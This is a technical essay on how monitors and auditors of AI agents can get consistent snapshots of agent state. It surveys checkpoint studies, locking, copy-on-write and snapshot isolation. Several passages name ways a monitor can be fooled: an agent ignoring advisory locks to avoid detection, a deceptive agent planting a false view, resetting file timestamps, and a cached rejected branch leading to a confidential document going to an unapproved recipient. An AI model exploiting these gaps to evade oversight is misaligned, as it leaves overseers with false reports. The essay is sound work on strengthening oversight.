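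The researchers took 347 task traces from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, and ran the tasks on all five systems, for 1,735 executions in total. The tasks included software engineering, system configuration, database queries and a simulated household. For each execution, the researchers picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own restore function and examined the result. Language-model agents did most of the analysis. They reconstructed which event had produced each version of a file or record, looked for combinations of versions that didn't fit together, and confirmed them after the restore. The researchers then inspected every case by hand.

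Two of their failure classes concern the agent's internal state. State is *missing* if the resumed agent depends on something outside the recovery boundary that comes back in a different version from the one at the checkpoint. State is *inconsistent* if the checkpoint covers two parts and one reflects an event whose cause is absent from the other. For example, an agent fixes a vulnerable file, tests it and notes in the conversation that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the test but the file from before the fix, the agent may submit the vulnerable file as tested.

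The table gives the number of executions out of 347 in which each failure occurred at the chosen checkpoint:

| System | What a checkpoint covers | When the system made it in the tests | Missing state | Inconsistent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | messages, intermediate results, pending steps | after each workflow step | 300 | 0 |
| CrewAI | task progress, outputs, agent memory | after each completed task | 328 | 0 |
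| Hermes | project files | before the agent changes files | 254 | 240 |
| Cline | project files, linked to a position in the task history | after file changes and terminal commands | 284 | 249 |
| E2B | files, memory and processes in the sandbox | after each tool call | 0 | 0 |

Inconsistent state appeared in 489 of the 1,735 executions (28%), all of them from Hermes and Cline, where the rate was about 70%. The other three systems had no cases. Missing state appeared in 1,166 executions (67%). In Hermes and Cline, the two failures often occurred together. Hermes had 494 failures of the two types across 347 executions, so at least 147 executions had both. The minimum for Cline is 186.

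The manual inspection found no errors in the counts of inconsistent state, but about 3% of the reported cases of missing state were wrong. Each count covers one random checkpoint per execution, so the share of executions with at least one bad checkpoint may be higher.

### Why LangGraph has no inconsistent checkpoints

LangGraph divides an agent's work into steps and saves its records in a checkpoint at the end of each one. The records in a checkpoint therefore come from the same point in the workflow and agree with one another. The checkpoint doesn't include the files that the agent edits, so any disagreement between files and records counts as missing state, not as an inconsistency within the checkpoint. The count of missing state was 300 of 347.

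Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a deployment manifest, a file that describes what to deploy. An agent checks the manifest and finds it valid, and a LangGraph-style framework saves that result. After a crash, the framework restores the saved result, but the workspace restarts from its original template. The agent then has an approval that looks valid for a manifest that nobody checked. This misleads an overseer as much as an inconsistent checkpoint would, even though every record inside the checkpoint is correct.

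*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes the same division in a system where several agents share a repository. The orchestrator, the program that assigns work to the agents, kept its plans and task statuses consistent throughout, but the repository became inconsistent. The orchestrator can check its own records directly, while errors in the repository may appear only when someone tries to upload the changes. For example, one agent might find no references to a parameter and remove its definition while another sees the definition and adds a reference. Both tasks can then be marked completed in the orchestrator's records, although the combined code is broken.

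An auditor who reads only the framework's records may therefore find no contradictions because the records cover so little. Adding project files to a checkpoint makes contradictions both possible and visible. The high counts for Hermes and Cline don't show that their checkpoints are worse for an auditor than LangGraph's. Wu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because the systems make checkpoints at different times.

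E2B avoids both failures inside the sandbox because it copies files and memory together during a brief pause. E2B has no automatic snapshot schedule, so the researchers chose when to take snapshots. They took one after each completed tool call, which also helped because the agent itself was not in the middle of an action.

### Errors that arise during the restore

Some of the 489 inconsistencies come from the way the systems restore checkpoints. Cline links every file snapshot to a position in the task history, but it lets the user restore the files, the history or both. If the user restores only the files, the agent continues with old files and a newer conversation. Hermes restores the files from the chosen checkpoint but removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. If the checkpoint is ten turns old, the conversation still describes about nine turns of work that the files no longer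 contain.

Wu and colleagues counted an inconsistency only if it appeared after a restore, and their figures don't separate errors in saving from errors in restoring. An auditor who opens a stored Cline snapshot and reads the task history up to the matching position would not see the mismatch that a partial restore creates. The 249 in 347 is therefore not an error rate for reading stored checkpoints. But an auditor can recreate the mismatch by comparing an old file snapshot with the full current conversation.

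Stored checkpoints also miss some states. Hermes makes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation, before the agent changes anything. If the agent edits a file three times in one turn, the checkpoint has the contents from before the first edit, and the two versions in between are lost. Hermes also leaves out files larger than 10 MB and by default keeps only 20 checkpoints per project. Wu and colleagues put Claude Code in the same group of systems but didn't test it.

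### Changes outside the checkpoint

In 198 executions (11%), something outside the agent's own state changed between the checkpoint and the restore, so a restored assumption no longer held. Even a perfect copy of the sandbox can't prevent this. It happened in 99 executions with LangGraph, 55 with E2B and 44 with Hermes. CrewAI had no such cases, but Wu and colleagues attribute this to timing, because its checkpoints were taken before the agent depended on anything external.

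The wording of saved records adds to the problem. The researchers found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on when someone reads them, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". If a checkpoint contains the note "the current state is safe", a later reader can't tell which state the agent meant unless the note also has a time or a version number.

Only 40 executions (2%) left behind an external action that the restored agent no longer had a record of. The benchmarks contain few external actions of this kind, and in a separate test built around payments, messages and resource changes, over 90% of recoveries went wrong. In the remaining class of failure, which occurred in 68% of executions, the agent takes a different path when it repeats its work. This concerns what a restored agent does next and has little bearing on what an observer reads.

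These results are better evidence of where mixed states come from than of how often a monitor will report one. All the executions used one model, DeepSeek-v4, and each task ran in an isolated sandbox, without colleagues or other teams' agents working on the same files. The count of inconsistent state uses the causal criterion, so it leaves out fictitious combinations like the one with network access and customer credentials. The number could be higher under the stricter point-in-time standard.

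### A rejected branch that stays in the cache

A transcript can also differ from what the model is working from. To save time, a server often keeps the KV cache, the model's stored computations for earlier text, from one request to the next. An application may reject an idea that an agent has explored and delete that branch from the transcript. Zhang and Yang (2026) showed in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that the branch can remain in the cache and influence what the model does next.

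In their test, an agent had to send a confidential document, and the rules allowed only the finance desk to receive it. A rejected branch named a different recipient. After the application deleted that branch, the researchers asked the model to complete the task with either the old cache or one the server had rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The new text given to the model was identical in both cases, and the unapproved recipient didn't appear in it.

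The researchers tried nine variants on each of seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 63 cases in total. With the old cache, the document went to the unapproved recipient in 25 cases. With a rebuilt cache, this never happened. All 25 errors also disappeared when the researchers replaced the recipient's name in the cached branch with neutral text of the same length, which rules out the cache's extra length as the cause.

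Four models accounted for all 25 cases. Two sent the document to the wrong recipient in all nine variants, one did so in six, and one did so in one. The three models that never did had 8, 14 and 36 billion parameters, so size didn't explain the difference. The rejected text didn't need to contain an instruction. In 7 of the 21 variants where it only mentioned the recipient, the model still sent the document there.

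The model chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, but the researchers designed the cases to provoke this error, so the figure does not estimate how often it happens in practice. For an auditor, it is more important that the cache still contained the rejected branch in all 63 cases, which made the cleaned transcript a false account of what the model was working from. In the 38 cases where the model chose the right recipient, its behaviour would not have revealed this.

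The same thing happened when Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own rollback function. They confirmed that LangGraph had removed the branch from its saved state, yet the document went to the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. LangGraph's guarantees do not cover the server's cache, so the rollback had worked as specified. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the number to 14 of 45.

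The error can occur only when an application keeps using the same session's cache after a rollback. Some servers, including the widely used vLLM, reuse cached results only for text that appears in the new request, so deleted text has no effect. Zhang and Yang list the internal caches of commercial providers as unknown.

### How to measure a live monitor

Lyu and colleagues came closest to observing the problem directly. In their Kubernetes run, one agent set the scope of its audit before another agent created the faulty canary. The run shows that the problem can occur on a real cluster, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it does.

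How to measure this depends on how the monitor works. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the agent at each tool call, calculates the state the call would produce, and blocks the call if that state breaks a rule. Such a monitor relies on its own record of the state, which in the formal model changes only through tool calls. A test would have to compare this record with the real environment, especially after a colleague or background process has changed something without a tool call.

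An experimenter could test a monitor that polls files and services by adapting the numbered list from *As if Time Had Stopped*. The test environment would give every write to the approvals, deployments and permissions the next number from a common counter and keep the full history. The monitor would run as usual. Afterwards the experimenter would check whether the values in each report had ever existed together, then repeat the test with a different reading order, longer pauses between reads or more agents.

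Detecting rare errors takes many checks. If one report in 100 is wrong and the errors are independent, an experimenter must check about 300 reports for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The checks should also cover busy periods, because a monitor could pass thousands of checks on an idle agent without ever reading during a write.

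## What changes when the observer locks or pauses the agent?

A report can only mix old and new values if something writes between the observer's reads. The observer can prevent this directly by blocking writes until it has finished. It can lock the values it is about to read, so that other programs can't change them, or pause the agent. Both methods can produce a point-in-time snapshot, but they slow the agent down, and neither works on services that belong to someone else.

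### Why one lock at a time isn't enough

A lock is a permission that a program obtains before it uses a piece of data. A program that only reads the data needs a *shared lock*, which any number of programs can hold at once. A program that writes needs an *exclusive lock*, which it can hold only while no other program has a lock of either kind on the same data. If a monitor holds a shared lock on the approvals file, other monitors can still read the file, but the agent has to wait before changing it.

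Locking each file while reading it prevents torn reads, because the agent can't be halfway through rewriting the file at the time. It doesn't prevent read skew if the observer releases each lock right after the read. Suppose files A (approved version) and D (deployed version) both contain 7. The observer locks A, reads 7 and releases the lock. A manager then approves version 8, and the agent locks A, changes it to 8 and releases it. The agent deploys the new version and updates D in the same way. The observer then locks D and reads 8. It reports that A is 7 and D is 8, a combination that never existed, even though the observer and the agent both respected every lock.

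*Two-phase locking* solves this. A program takes all the locks it needs before it releases any. The observer locks A and reads 7, keeps that lock while it locks D and reads 7, and then releases both. The agent can't set A to 8 until the observer has finished, so the report is 7/7.

The method works for any number of values. If the observer locks item i at time aᵢ and releases it at time rᵢ, the item can't change in between. Two-phase locking guarantees that

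$$\max_i a_i \le \min_i r_i$$

so there is a moment when the observer holds every lock, and all the reported values were true at that moment. The order of the reads no longer matters.

The agent may still be halfway through an update at that moment. If it locks and writes A and D separately, the observer can read them between the two writes and report 8/7. That is harmless under the approval rule, but some other invariants are false between two writes. To prevent such reads, the agent also has to use two-phase locking and keep its first lock until it has made both writes. Berenson and colleagues state the general result for databases: if all transactions lock whatever they read or write, in two phases, the outcome is the same as if they had run one after another.

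### What does a lock cost?

A monitor that takes its locks once every T seconds and holds them for h seconds blocks writers for a fraction h/T of the time. If it holds the locks while a language model spends 30 seconds judging the files, a check every minute blocks writers half the time. If a script instead copies the files in 50 milliseconds and releases the locks before giving the copy to the model, checks at the same interval block writers 0.083% of the time.

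The difference in delay is even larger. A write that arrives at a random moment meets a lock with probability h/T and then waits h/2 on average, so the average delay over all writes is

$$\frac{h}{T}\cdot\frac{h}{2} = \frac{h^2}{2T}$$

The average delay is 7.5 seconds for the model that holds the locks and about 21 microseconds for the script. Holding the locks for 1/600 as long reduces the average delay by a factor of 360,000. The formula assumes that writes arrive independently and don't queue behind one another. An agent that stops at a blocked write and then has several more to make doesn't quite fit these assumptions, but the script still delays it far less.

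If the monitor holds the locks until it has decided, its verdict still applies to the locked values when it reports. A verdict on a copy may be out of date by then, which is usually acceptable for a routine report. If the monitor has to approve a particular deployment, the designer can hold back only that deployment until the monitor decides, and let the agent do other work.

### One lock for the whole sandbox

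To lock files individually, a designer has to know which ones belong together. *Planarian* avoids this by using a single lock for each sandbox. Tool calls take the lock in shared mode, even when they write, so several can run in parallel. A snapshot takes it in exclusive mode. This looks like a reversal of the usual roles, but the lock is only meant to keep tool calls apart from snapshots and rollbacks, not from one another.

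A snapshot goes as follows:

1. The harness sends a request to the language model. While the agent waits for the reply, a background worker asks for the exclusive lock.
2. Any tool calls in progress finish, and new ones can't start.
3. Planarian freezes every process in the sandbox.
4. It saves the processes' memory, takes a snapshot of the filesystem and notes its current position in the sequence of requests to outside services.
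5. It unfreezes the processes, and new tool calls can start once it has finished. The snapshot counts as valid only if every part of step 4 succeeded.

The freeze in step 3 is necessary because a tool call may have left a process running, such as a development server, that doesn't hold the lock and could keep writing. The processes stay frozen throughout step 4, so the saved memory and files come from the same moment even though Planarian copies them one after the other.

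In tests with recorded tool calls, Planarian's snapshots after each call added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software-configuration tasks. A simpler method that saved the full state after each call added 20% and 59%, respectively. Planarian added 3% for 50 database tasks, where it also had to track and undo changes to a remote database. Part of that increase came from the agent sending several requests in a row, with no wait for the model during which Planarian could take a snapshot without adding time.

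A monitor that runs on its own schedule could cause much longer delays. Suppose it requests the exclusive lock while the agent is running a ten-minute build. The monitor has to wait for the build to finish, and other tool calls can't start in the meantime, so a 50-millisecond copy can delay the agent for ten minutes. The overhead formula doesn't include this wait. The monitor can avoid it by requesting the lock only when no call is running, but then the agent's work determines when the monitor can observe it.

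Taking snapshots may also change what an agent does. The researchers who tested Planarian with three computer games were concerned that snapshots could alter the timing of the frames, so they included an agent whose state was saved after each step but which couldn't return to a saved state. This agent scored higher than the one without snapshots. The difference may partly be chance, but it is a reason for evaluators not to assume that a monitored agent behaves exactly like an unmonitored one.

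### How long do the pauses last?

E2B, the service that had no inconsistent checkpoints in the recovery tests, runs each sandbox as a small virtual machine and pauses the entire machine for a snapshot. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how long this takes and compared it with their own system. They replayed the work of coding agents that try several solutions and often return to an earlier state, with about 26 checkpoints per run:

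| Method | What it saves | Average time per checkpoint | Average time the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 1,072 ms |
| CubeSandbox | whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 840 ms |
| standard Linux process dump plus file copy | agent's processes and files | 568 ms | 91 ms |
| DeltaBox | agent's processes and files | 10.8 ms | 0 ms |

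Saving and restoring took 41.5% of total running time with E2B. Saving accounted for 71% of that, so the agents spent about 29% of their time waiting for checkpoints. According to Dong and colleagues, E2B's documentation gives a pause of around 4 seconds per gibibyte of memory. The lower figure in the table is for a version that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint.

DeltaBox takes a checkpoint when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model. The agent's process duplicates itself, which takes only about 9 milliseconds because the duplicate at first shares the original's memory. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and writes it to disk in the background. At the same time, it makes the current files read-only and directs later changes to a new layer. The checkpoint does involve a pause, but the table shows zero because the checkpoint finished before the model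 replied, so the agent lost no time.

*Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same waiting time without changing the agent. It puts a relay between the agent and the model. The agent sends its next request only after its previous tool calls have finished, so Crab forwards the request and starts a checkpoint. If the reply arrives before the checkpoint is complete, Crab holds it until then. Replies typically took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds in the three agent set-ups tested, more than enough time for a 50-millisecond copy of a few files. With 64 sandboxes on one machine, the extra delay was 0.44% of task time at the 95th percentile.

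Pauses measured on a quiet machine can be much shorter than those on a busy one. In Crab's tests, a filesystem snapshot took at most 22 milliseconds, but saving the memory of running processes took 1.3 seconds when 16 sandboxes each saved 128 MB at once, and 47 seconds when 64 sandboxes each saved 1 GB. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, saving everything after every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. A monitor that only needs files can therefore take snapshots far more often than one that also needs process memory.

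Crab reduces overhead by saving only what has changed, since over 75% of turns changed nothing that a restored agent would need. If a turn changes only files, Crab combines the new files with the most recent copy of the processes. This gives a state that existed, as long as the processes haven't changed since that copy. But when the agent itself runs inside the sandbox, Crab is designed to ignore changes to the agent's own memory, because they happen on almost every turn. A checkpoint may then contain the agent's memory from turn 2 and the files from turn 3.

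Wu and colleagues' system, Crab, deals with this during the restore. The restored agent repeats its old requests, and Crab answers them from a stored record, without running the actions again, until the agent's state matches the files. An auditor who opened the checkpoint without restoring it would see an agent state and files that never existed together.

### What happens inside a tool call

An observer that uses locks to wait until tool calls finish avoids reporting combinations of values that never existed together, but it misses every state that exists only during a call. Suppose a single command copies a customer list to a temporary file, uploads it and deletes the file. The snapshots before and after the command can be identical. If the file exists for two seconds, a monitor that lists the directory once a minute without locks has a 1 in 30 chance of detecting it, while a monitor that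 waits for the command to finish will always miss it.

The text of a command may not show what it will change, either. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls in the Terminal-Bench runs that Crab's designers analysed. Of 12,483 such commands, only 5.3% contained the symbol that redirects output, for example to a file, and 1.0% explicitly started something in the background. A command that runs a Python script looks the same whether the script prints a number or changes a hundred files.

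Crab could do better, because its monitoring code in the Linux kernel records when programs in the sandbox create, write, rename or delete files. Another part of Crab then works out the net change since the last checkpoint and ignores files that no longer exist. This is right for recovery, because a restored agent doesn't need a file it had already deleted. An overseer who wants to know about the customer list would need to keep the original record.

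DeltaBox can optionally skip the full checkpoint after commands that only read, such as searching a file or printing its contents, because the agent can repeat them after a restore. In its tests, this applied to 77% of checkpoints. DeltaBox still records the command itself, which helps auditors because a read can matter even when it changes nothing on disk. For example, printing a password file puts the password into the agent's context.

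### When locks fail

Ordinary file locks on Linux are advisory, so a program that never asks for a lock can still write to the file. A monitor may hold a lock on the approvals file while a colleague changes it in a text editor that doesn't use locks. Planarian's lock likewise applies only to calls that go through Planarian. This is a particular weakness in oversight, because an agent trying to avoid detection could also ignore the lock.

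A pause imposed from outside doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can come when the agent is partway through writing a file. The observer then gets an accurate copy of an incomplete file. DeltaBox avoids this by waiting until the agent has no file operation in progress, so it again relies on the agent's program to reach that point and stop there. The pause must also cover every process that can write to the files. If two sandboxes share a folder and the observer pauses only one, the other can still change the files in it.

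Locks can also cause a *deadlock*. Suppose the agent uses two-phase locking and has locked A and needs D, while the observer has locked D and needs A. Neither will release its lock, so neither can continue. This is especially likely if the observer reads D before A, the order that avoids false alarms when there are no locks. With two-phase locking, the order no longer affects the report's accuracy, so the observer can avoid deadlock by taking its locks in the same order as the agent.

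Databases usually detect deadlocks and cancel one of the transactions. Programs that use separate lock files generally need a time limit on waiting. The observer should be the one to give up, because it can repeat its reads without side effects, while an agent that abandons an update may leave work half done. A monitor can also deadlock with itself. If a monitoring model takes a sandbox's exclusive lock and then tries to open a file through an ordinary tool call, the call will never start, because it needs the shared lock, which the exclusive lock blocks.

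Neither method works on outside services. Planarian can't pause a remote database, so it waits for its own requests to finish and assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent can see. A snapshot records only a position in the sequence of the agent's requests, not a copy of the remote data. If a colleague changes the deployed version through the hosting company's website, the change doesn't appear in that sequence.

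Planarian also rejects requests to change outside services if it can't undo the change. The prototype can undo database commands, but it can't recall a delivered email. This protection therefore restricts what the agent can do as well as when it can do it.

### Linux and SQL Server accept some errors

The Linux file `/proc/PID/maps` lists the memory regions a running program uses and the files loaded into them. A security monitor can read it to find out what code an agent's process has loaded. Linux used to lock the program's entire memory layout while producing each page of the list, so a low-priority monitor could delay an important program. In 2025, Linux developers decided that this kind of monitoring was blocking other programs too much.

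The list wasn't fully consistent even then, because Linux released the lock between pages. A kernel documentation patch from 2016, *[patch 115/127] Documentation/filesystems/proc.txt*, describes reading the file as "inherently racy", with consistent output guaranteed only within a single read call. Baghdasaryan (2025), in *[PATCH v6 7/8] fs/proc/task_mmu*, proposed locking one region at a time instead. In a test of an earlier version, with two processes reading the list continuously, changes to the memory layout became almost ten times faster.

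This is the same as locking A and D separately, and it has the same drawback. Two neighbouring lines on one page can now come from different moments. Baghdasaryan acknowledged this and argued that programs already had to cope with differences between pages, so they should be able to cope with differences within one. He described this as an assumption.

He did rule out one kind of error. Suppose region A covers addresses 100–200. After the reader finds A but before it locks A, the program shrinks A to 140–200 and puts a new region B at 100–140. The reader would then report A at 140–200 and a gap at 100–140, although those addresses were in use both before and after the change. To prevent this, Linux looks again whenever it finds a gap and the memory layout may have changed. If the second look doesn't confirm the first, Linux briefly locks the whole layout to find the right region.

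A reviewer, Vlastimil Babka, noticed that in one place the code did not check whether it had obtained a lock. If the request failed, which was possible in theory, the reader would have continued without protection. Baghdasaryan agreed to fix it. A follow-up from August 2025, Baghdasaryan's *[PATCH v3 0/3] execute PROCMAP_QUERY ioctl under per-vma lock*, treats the new method as already in place and extends it to another way of querying the same information.

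An agent monitor can use a similar second reading. It reads A and then D without locks, and accepts the result if D isn't greater than A. Otherwise it takes both locks and reads again before raising an alarm. In the earlier example with a 2-second window and varying deployment times, 3.5% of checks gave a false alarm. If the agent commits no violations, a monitor that checks once a minute would take the locks about 50 times a day instead of 1,440. But a real violation may end before the second reading, so the monitor should at least keep a record of the first.

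In Microsoft's SQL Server database, whoever writes a query can choose whether it locks the data it reads. Under the "read uncommitted" setting, a query takes no shared locks on the data and doesn't wait for other transactions' exclusive locks. Long reports can therefore run without blocking writers, but they may contain changes that never take effect. For example, an agent might set the deployed version to 8 inside a transaction, and the deployment might then fail, causing the database to cancel the change. A monitor that reads the version between the update and the cancellation will report 8. Because a single read can produce this false report, shortening the read window or changing the order of reads can't rule it out.

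## Can an observer get a true snapshot while the agent keeps running?

An observer can take a true snapshot without locks or pauses if the system that stores or writes the data supports it. At minimum, every write must leave a mark that later writes don't erase. If the storage also keeps the old content, the observer can read it long after the agent has overwritten it.

### Reading everything twice

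The simplest method needs no help from the agent. The observer reads all the values, then reads them all again, and accepts the result if nothing has changed. In the approval example, the first pass gives the impossible 7/8 and the second gives 8/8, so the observer rejects the result and tries again.

Rereading a value to check that it hasn't changed doesn't work when the value can change and then change back. Suppose an agent may connect to a customer database only while it has permission. The permission P and the connection C are both off at first. For each job, the harness switches P on, the agent opens C, does its work and closes C, and the harness switches P off. An observer reads P just before a job, C during the job, and P again after the job. P is off both times and C is on, so the observer reports an open connection without permission. That state never existed, because P was on the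 whole time C was on.

A second read of C would catch the mistake, unless the agent has started another job by then. Suppose a job starts every ten seconds, with P on from second 1 to second 7 and C on from second 2 to second 6. An observer that reads one value every five seconds, alternating between P and C, finds P off at second 0, C on at second 5, P off at second 10 and C on at second 15. Both passes show P off and C on, and a third would too, though C is never on while P is off. Scheduled jobs and monitors both tend to run at round-number intervals, so the same false reading can repeat all day.

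### Version numbers

*Atomic Snapshots of Shared Memory* (Afek, Attiya and colleagues, 1993) starts from the fact that two matching passes do prove a snapshot if every write leaves a unique and permanent mark, usually a version number that goes up by one each time. An observer who reads the permission as "off 0" and later as "off 2" knows that it was written twice in between.

The proof is short. Let aᵢ be the time of the first read of item i and bᵢ the time of the second. If the version number is the same both times, the item didn't change between aᵢ and bᵢ. The second pass starts only after the first has ended, so

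$$\max_i a_i \le \min_i b_i$$

and all the values held together at every moment between the two passes. Two-phase locking guarantees the same condition in advance, whereas here the observer finds out afterwards whether it was met.

Within a pass, the observer can read the items in any order or in parallel, but the first pass must finish before the second begins. An observer who reads A twice and then D twice can get 7, 7, 8 and 8, with matching version numbers each time, and still report the impossible 7/8. The last item read in the first pass doesn't need a second read, because all the others still had their reported values when the observer read it. Two items therefore take three reads, and the sequence P, C, P that failed above works once P has a version number.

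The writer has to store the value and its version number in a single step, or the observer may get a new value with an old number. A file's modification time can serve as the version number, but any program or agent can set it back with one command. Numbers that the harness or a database assigns are harder to falsify.

How long the observer has to keep trying depends on how busy the agent is. If writes arrive at random at a total rate λ and one pass takes time L, the chance that two successive passes match is

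$$P(\text{match}) = e^{-\lambda L}$$

For a script with a 50-millisecond pass and one write every 20 seconds on average, this chance is 99.75%. A language model that spends ten seconds on each of five values needs 50 seconds for a pass, which lowers the chance to 8%. It needs about 12 comparisons on average, which take around eleven minutes. With a write every 5 seconds, it would need about 22,000 comparisons, or nearly 13 days.

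### How writers can help a reader finish

A reader can therefore wait indefinitely while the agents keep working. Afek and colleagues solved this by making every writer do some of the reader's work. In their basic algorithm, n programs share a memory with one slot for each program. Each program writes only to its own slot but can read all of them. A slot holds its program's current value, a version number and a *view*, which is a copy of all n values from an earlier snapshot.

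A program that wants to write first takes a snapshot of all the slots. It then puts its new value, the next version number and the snapshot into its own slot in one step. To take a snapshot, a program does the following:

1. It reads all the slots twice.
2. If no version number has changed, it returns the values.
3. If some numbers have changed, it notes which writers moved. If one of them had already moved in an earlier comparison, it returns the view in that writer's slot.
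4. Otherwise it goes back to step 1.

The monitor has to wait for an agent's second write because the view stored with the first may be too old. Suppose a monitor starts reading at second 0, and an agent that took its snapshot four seconds earlier writes its value at second 1. The monitor detects the new version number, but the view in the slot may lack changes made in those four seconds. The agent then writes again at second 6. Since a writer finishes one update before it begins the next, the agent must have taken its second snapshot between second 1 and second 6, while the monitor was reading, so the monitor can safely return that view.

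The agent may also have borrowed its view from a third program, which then must have started and finished its snapshot while the agent was taking its own. Such a chain can't be longer than the number of programs, so it ends with a program that got two matching passes. The monitor's report is therefore always a snapshot of a single moment between the monitor's first and last reads.

The procedure has to end because each failed comparison reveals at least one writer that moved. After n failures the reader has run out of new writers, so by comparison n + 1 it has either two matching passes or a writer that moved twice. Each comparison takes 2n reads, which gives a maximum of

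$$2n(n+1)$$

reads, or 220 for 10 programs and 20,200 for 100. Every write costs as much, since it begins with a snapshot. In return, nobody ever waits for anyone else. If an agent crashes in the middle of an update, its slot simply stops changing, whereas a crashed agent that held a lock could block all the others.

When several programs can write to the same item, the reader has to see a writer move three times. The view no longer fits in the same slot as the value, so each update takes several separate writes, and the reader may notice the same update twice. The limit rises to 2n + 1 comparisons.

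Afek and colleagues also give algorithms that replace the ever-growing version numbers with pairs of bits. The reader has to write some of those bits, so a monitor would need write access to the shared memory. A designer can usually avoid this by keeping version numbers, because a 64-bit number wouldn't run out for over 500,000 years at a million updates per second.

Borrowing is less suitable for monitoring agents because the algorithm assumes that every program follows the procedure. A monitor that borrows a view repeats whatever the agent stored in its slot, so a deceptive agent could store a false view. The harness could do all the writing for the agent, but a shell command that changes a file directly would bypass it. A monitor for untrusted agents can instead rely on version numbers alone and report that it couldn't get a snapshot if the passes never match.

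### Copy-on-write

With *copy-on-write*, the agent's programs don't have to follow any procedure, because the operating system or the storage does the work. For a computer's memory, it goes like this:

1. At the starting time, the snapshot software removes the permission to write from every page of memory.
2. It copies the pages one at a time in the background and restores the permission for each page once it has a copy.
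3. If a program tries to write to a page that is still waiting, the processor interrupts it. The software copies the old page, restores the permission and lets the write go ahead.

Ottmann and colleagues recommend copy-on-write for taking a point-in-time snapshot without freezing the machine, because every page in the copy has the content it had at the start. In the approval example, the software saves the old 7 before the agent's write at second 1 takes effect, so an observer who reads the copy at second 7 gets 7/7.

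An investigator could do this by changing the operating system's own page tables, but Ottmann and colleagues object that this alters the examined system too much. They prefer to do it from a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. If the computer isn't a virtual machine, some methods can insert a hypervisor beneath the operating system while it runs.

Only the first write to each page causes an interruption, so a program that changes the same page a million times during the copy is interrupted only once. The slowdown is greatest right after the copy starts, when nearly every write is to a protected page.

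Some filesystems, such as Btrfs and ZFS, work this way all the time. They write changed data to a new place on the disk and then update the index that points to it. To take a snapshot, the filesystem keeps the old index and the data it points to, which takes very little time even for a large disk. The read-only file layers in DeltaBox use the same principle. A monitoring model can spend half an hour reading the snapshot, and everything it reads comes from one moment, although that moment is half an hour old when it finishes.

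However, the snapshot may start at a bad moment. Suppose an agent is changing a password that 12 services use. It changes the password on the server and then edits the services' configuration files one after another. A snapshot taken after the fifth file shows seven services with the wrong password. That was the true state at the time, but it lasted for a second and the agent was about to fix it. A snapshot can also catch a half-written file, as a badly timed pause can. Copy-on-write copies exactly what was on the disk, with no information about which changes belong together.

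This can produce many useless alarms. If an agent makes six updates a minute and each one breaks a rule for 0.2 seconds, 2% of snapshots will show a violation. A monitor that takes one snapshot a minute will raise about 29 such alarms a day. Suppose it instead takes another snapshot one second later and raises an alarm only when both show a violation. If the updates come at random, both will show one roughly 0.04% of the time, which is about one alarm every two days. However, the monitor will miss real violations that end within that second.

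### Snapshot isolation

A database can avoid these half-finished states because the agent declares which steps belong together by putting them into one transaction. Other transactions then see either all of that transaction's changes or none.

Berenson and colleagues defined *snapshot isolation* in 1995. The database keeps several versions of each row and records when each was committed. A transaction that starts at time s always reads the newest version committed by time s. Later commits don't affect what it reads, so it can run for any length of time without blocking writers. If two overlapping transactions change the same row, only one can commit.

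A monitor gets this protection only if it reads everything in one transaction with the right setting. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, snapshot isolation is called REPEATABLE READ. The default setting, READ COMMITTED, takes a new snapshot for every query. A monitor that reads the approved version with one query and the deployed version with the next can therefore report 7/8 again, even though the database supports snapshots. According to *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on an Amazon database, most customers of Amazon's related Aurora service choose REPEATABLE READ or even READ COMMITTED. An auditor should check which setting the monitor used before relying on its report.

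Snapshot isolation can also let agents break a rule that each of them checked, a problem called write skew. The PostgreSQL wiki gives the example of a bank that lets customers withdraw up to the total of all their accounts. A customer with $500 in each of two accounts submits two $900 withdrawals at the same moment, one from each account. Both transactions read a total of $1,000 and go ahead. They change different rows, so the database finds no conflict, and the customer ends up $800 overdrawn.

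A monitor that reports the overdraft is correct, but the overdraft doesn't mean that either transaction skipped the check. *Aurora DSQL* treats write skew as the main drawback of snapshot isolation, the only isolation level the database offers. The database's developers advise customers to design their data so that conflicting transactions have to write to the same row, or to use FOR UPDATE, which makes the database treat a row that a transaction has read as if the transaction had written to it.

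### A true report that fits no order of events

Database researchers had assumed that read-only transactions were safe from such problems under snapshot isolation, according to *A read-only transaction anomaly under snapshot isolation* (2021), a walk-through of the 2004 paper with the same title. That paper, *A Read-Only Transaction Anomaly Under Snapshot Isolation* (Fekete, O'Neil and O'Neil, 2004), gave a counterexample. Brooker (2025), in *What Fekete's Anomaly Can Teach Us About Isolation*, recalls finding it "spooky" when he first read about it.

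A customer has a checking account and a savings account, both with a balance of 0. The bank charges a fee of 1 if a withdrawal makes the total negative. Three transactions overlap:

1. A withdrawal of 10 from checking begins and reads both balances as 0.
2. A deposit of 20 into savings begins and commits.
3. A report begins, reads checking as 0 and savings as 20, and finishes.
4. The withdrawal commits. It still sees the old total of 0, so it includes the fee and sets checking to −11.

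The report was true, because the balances really were 0 and 20 between the deposit and the end of the withdrawal. The final balances are −11 and 20. But if the three transactions had run one after another, no order could have produced both that report and those balances:

| Order | Report (checking/savings) | Final balances |
|---|---|---|
| deposit, report, withdrawal | 0/20 | −10/20 |
| deposit, withdrawal, report | −10/20 | −10/20 |
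| report, deposit, withdrawal | 0/0 | −10/20 |
| report, withdrawal, deposit | 0/0 | −11/20 |
| withdrawal, deposit, report | −11/20 | −11/20 |
| withdrawal, report, deposit | −11/0 | −11/20 |
| **what happened** | **0/20** | **−11/20** |

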